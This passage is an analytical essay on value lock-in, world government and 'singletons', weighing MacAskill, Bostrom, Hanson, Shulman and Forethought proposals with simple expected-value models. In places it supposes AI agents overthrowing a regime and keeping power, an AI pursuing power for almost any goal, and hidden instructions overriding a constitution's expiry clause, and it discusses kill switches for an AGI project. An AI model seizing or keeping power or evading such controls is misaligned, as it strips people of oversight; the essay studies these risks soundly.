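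Some of the mechanisms MacAskill describes work by shaping people's minds. A religious zealot might alter his own brain so that no evidence could shake his faith. Parents or governments might choose the values of the next generation, and society would then lose the new views young people bring. A dictator could even do without surveillance if he ruled people designed to approve of him. Bostrom had thought a singleton might last for ever by stopping internal challengers, but on MacAskill's account such challengers might never arise.

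Other mechanisms reduce surprises. Once people have invented nearly everything there is to invent, no new technology will upset the existing order, and superintelligent advisers will help rulers avoid blunders. A reader of MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, thought that fewer surprises would account for much of the permanence on their own. The reader argued that values and institutions will change more slowly as technological, economic and demographic change slows, since much of the change in them comes from these sources. If that is right, errors could also last a very long time in a world with many countries.

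A regime does not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can probably hold power for only ten years. They use those years to make themselves secure for another 20, then use the 20 to gain another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of losing power were 10 per cent in every period, the regime would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about ten thousand years, and would eventually fall. If the chance halved each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the regime would have an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

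MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That is, he thinks events before 2100 may settle much of how good the future will be.

### Doubts about permanence

MacAskill had made a related argument in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, which compares present society to molten glass that may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of the book's claims contentious: that society is now relatively plastic, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows a pattern of early plasticity followed by rigidity. The later essay depends less on this pattern because it relies mainly on technologies that past rulers did not have. History therefore offers little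 direct evidence for its argument, since nobody has seen an AI-run government last for ten years.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his case. He admits in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that in the longer term AI will make authoritarian states less secure. AI agents can cross borders, break the law and undermine a regime, and secret police can't frighten them into confessing. If machines also take over most work, the regime will have many redundant and disaffected citizens. This is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary dictatorship can make itself permanent just by buying AI, but it is less reassuring about a singleton, which would have no foreign rivals to send hostile agents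 across its borders. Angry citizens would also have less leverage if the regime no longer needed them as workers or soldiers. And if AI agents overthrew the regime, they might not give power back to people.

### Lock-in without a singleton

Errors could also become permanent without a singleton. MacAskill points out that individual countries could use AI to make their own constitutions permanent. If defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way, no country could conquer another, and bad regimes could survive alongside good ones for ever. The bad regimes could also close their borders and censor foreign ideas. The processes on Bostrom's list would then do little to correct them, even though several countries still existed.

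Suppose each of ten equally large countries has a 30 per cent chance of making a terrible error permanent. On average, 30 per cent of humanity will live with such an error. If a singleton has the same chance of error, the average is the same, but either everyone suffers or nobody does. Having separate countries makes it very likely that at least one avoids the error, which matters a great deal if that country could later help the others. But separate countries reduce the average only if they can still learn from or help one another.

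Space settlement could make an early division of resources permanent. If settlers can easily defend a star system, whoever claims it first may keep it for as long as they like. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. A brief race could therefore decide who owns nearly everything. An auction might be more orderly, but it would favour whoever was richest at the time.

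Forethought suggests that countries might also use advanced AI to make irrevocable commitments, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if retaliation would harm them too. Such a promise might prevent a war. But if two rivals made incompatible promises, neither could back down after discovering the mistake.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson agrees with most of MacAskill's book, including its call for more experiments with institutions, but complains that its account of value lock-in mixes different things together. Values might stop changing because a supreme power forbids change, or because competition has eliminated everyone whose values put them at a disadvantage. Preventing a singleton protects people from the supreme power but not from the effects of competition.

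In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated the risk of harmful lock-in under four ways of handling AI. They rated it high for an American project that seeks control over AI worldwide, and middling for the other three: an internationally enforced halt, light regulation of private companies, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI. They based these ratings on judgment rather than measurement. Still, both researchers are very worried about lock-in, and they did not think that leaving AI to competing companies would avoid it.

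### Whether a singleton would dissolve itself

During the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman argued that uncertainty about morality supports a singleton. He wrote that a singleton can dissolve itself, so it could still let colonists leave if people later decided that competition was better. Nobody could recall a wave of competing colonisers that had already left, because nobody could catch them.

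Suppose people think it equally likely that the best future has a singleton or competing colonists, and that the right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Releasing the colonists now then has an expected value of 5. Keeping a singleton while people work out the answer is worth 10 if it is certain to step aside when it should, but about 6.7 if it would do so only a third of the time. A 25 per cent chance that the singleton turns bad in the meantime, making the outcome worth nothing, would reduce the 6.7 to 5, the same as releasing the colonists now. Shulman's point therefore depends heavily on how likely the singleton is to give up power.

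There is some evidence that rulers can give up power. Sulla resigned as dictator of Rome, and the parliament that Franco left behind in Spain voted in 1976 for a reform that replaced it with an elected one. But a 1933 German law that let Hitler's government legislate without parliament for four years was renewed by his obedient parliament in 1937 and 1939. Spain's leaders also had an outside reason to reform, since they wanted to join the European Community, which admitted only democracies. A singleton's leaders would have no outside group of states to join.

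Even a well-meaning ruler has a reason to stay in power. MacAskill observes that power helps people protect whatever they value, so giving it up can seem morally reckless. A liberal world government might fear that fascists would take over if it dissolved itself, and could reasonably decide to wait another year. The same reasoning would apply the next year. If a government had a 2 per cent chance each year of dissolving itself and a 4 per cent chance of making its rule irreversible, it would dissolve itself first only a third of the time. A dictator might also choose to cede power, but MacAskill thinks dictators are less likely to reflect on their values, because nobody can make them listen to opposing arguments.

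One participant in the 2008 debate preferred contending powers, even with many casualties, arguing that a tyrant would eventually seize control of any singleton and freedom would then have little hope of reviving. Another replied that Lord Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt applies to humans, not to a well-designed AI. This reply has some force, since an AI need not have a human appetite for status. But power would be useful to an AI with almost any long-term goal, so its designers could not rely on its lack of ambition.

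The founders of a singleton could give it an expiry date. If the methods that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe can make machines uphold a constitution for a million years, they can also make machines uphold a clause that ends the constitution after 50 years. The technology that makes permanent rule possible could therefore make temporary rule much more credible than it has ever been. The founders would still have to choose to include the clause, and people would need a way to check that no hidden instruction overrode it.

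MacAskill has since proposed temporary arrangements himself. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), he and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a world government without anyone planning it, if progress were fast enough to give the project a decisive strategic advantage. They recommend that its member countries govern it under an explicitly interim agreement, because designing a good world government is very hard and people will do it better later, with advanced AI's help. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) requires permanent arrangements within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

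Their model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements in 1964. The United States then held about 61 per cent of the votes. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 allowed no member more than 40 per cent. This shows that a dominant country can give up control on schedule. But other countries could have built their own satellites if the United States had refused, whereas a country with a decisive lead in AI could ignore threats to build a rival system.

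The draft therefore gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The switches would help if one country tried to seize the project early, but would be of little use once the AI had built robots and computers elsewhere. The members would have to renegotiate before then or find another way to keep their leverage.

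A temporary order is worth the risk only if people use the time well. In Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a critic of MacAskill's more recent work on ethics draws on Karl Popper, who attacked the belief that a powerful enough intellectual method can spare people from working out answers for themselves. If Popper was right, a century of study by a committee and its AI advisers would not be enough, and a temporary singleton should let provinces try different ways of life and ask the people who lived them what went wrong.

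### Comparing the two risks

The acceptable chance of a bad singleton depends on how bad it would be and on the risk humanity would face without any singleton. In a simple model, humanity without a singleton faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction per century for the next five centuries and is safe afterwards, so its chance of surviving is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Survival in freedom has a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A good singleton eliminates the risk, so it is also worth 1.

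Creating a singleton is better only if its expected value is above 0.59. If a good singleton is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the chance of a bad one must be below 41 per cent. But a bad singleton could be worse than extinction. MacAskill thinks that the people most likely to become world dictators are also more likely to be sadists, narcissists or psychopaths, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. If a bad singleton is worth minus one half and its chance is *b*, creating a singleton is worth (1 − *b*) − *b*/2, which is above 0.59 only if *b* is below 27 per cent.

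| Value of a bad singleton | Creating one is better if the chance of a bad one is below |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (poor, but much better than extinction) | 59% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 41% |
| −0.5 | 27% |
| −1 (as bad as a free future is good) | 20% |

If the 10 per cent risk continued for ten centuries instead of five, the 41 per cent limit would rise to 65 per cent. If the risk halved each century, the limit would fall to 18 per cent.

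The model also assumes that survival without a singleton leads to a good future. But a singleton might form later, perhaps designed by whoever won a race. If that happened in half of the futures in which humanity survived, and 60 per cent of those singletons were bad and worth 0, surviving would be worth 0.7 on average, and the limit would rise from 41 to 59 per cent. Errors made permanent by competing countries would also lower the value of surviving and so raise the limit.

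Other omissions make a singleton look better than it is. Even a good singleton might have an accident or start a war while forming. If it had a 95 per cent chance of surviving the five centuries, the limit would fall from 41 to 38 per cent. Extinction might also be less final than the model assumes. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If there were an even chance of an equally good replacement, the limit would fall to about 20 per cent. This adjustment would not apply if an AI killed everyone and kept control of the Earth.

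The most important omission may be the option to wait. Suppose a singleton created today would have a 30 per cent chance of being bad, and that a good one is worth 1 and a bad one 0. Creating it is then worth 0.7, which is better than never having one. But if a century of research and experiment could reduce the chance of a bad one to 15 per cent, with a 10 per cent risk of extinction in the meantime, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. If research could only reduce the chance to 25 per cent, waiting would be worth about 0.68, so acting now would be better. Waiting is also less attractive if someone else is likely to create a worse singleton first.

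All of this depends on an estimate of how likely a singleton is to be bad, and the people with the power to create one would probably make that estimate themselves. *Singleton* warns that people who push for a particular kind of paradise are the least reliable judges of whether it will work. Founders who put the chance of failure at 20 per cent would go ahead under most versions of the model. If the true chance were 45 per cent, going ahead would be a mistake under many of those versions, and possibly one that nobody could correct.
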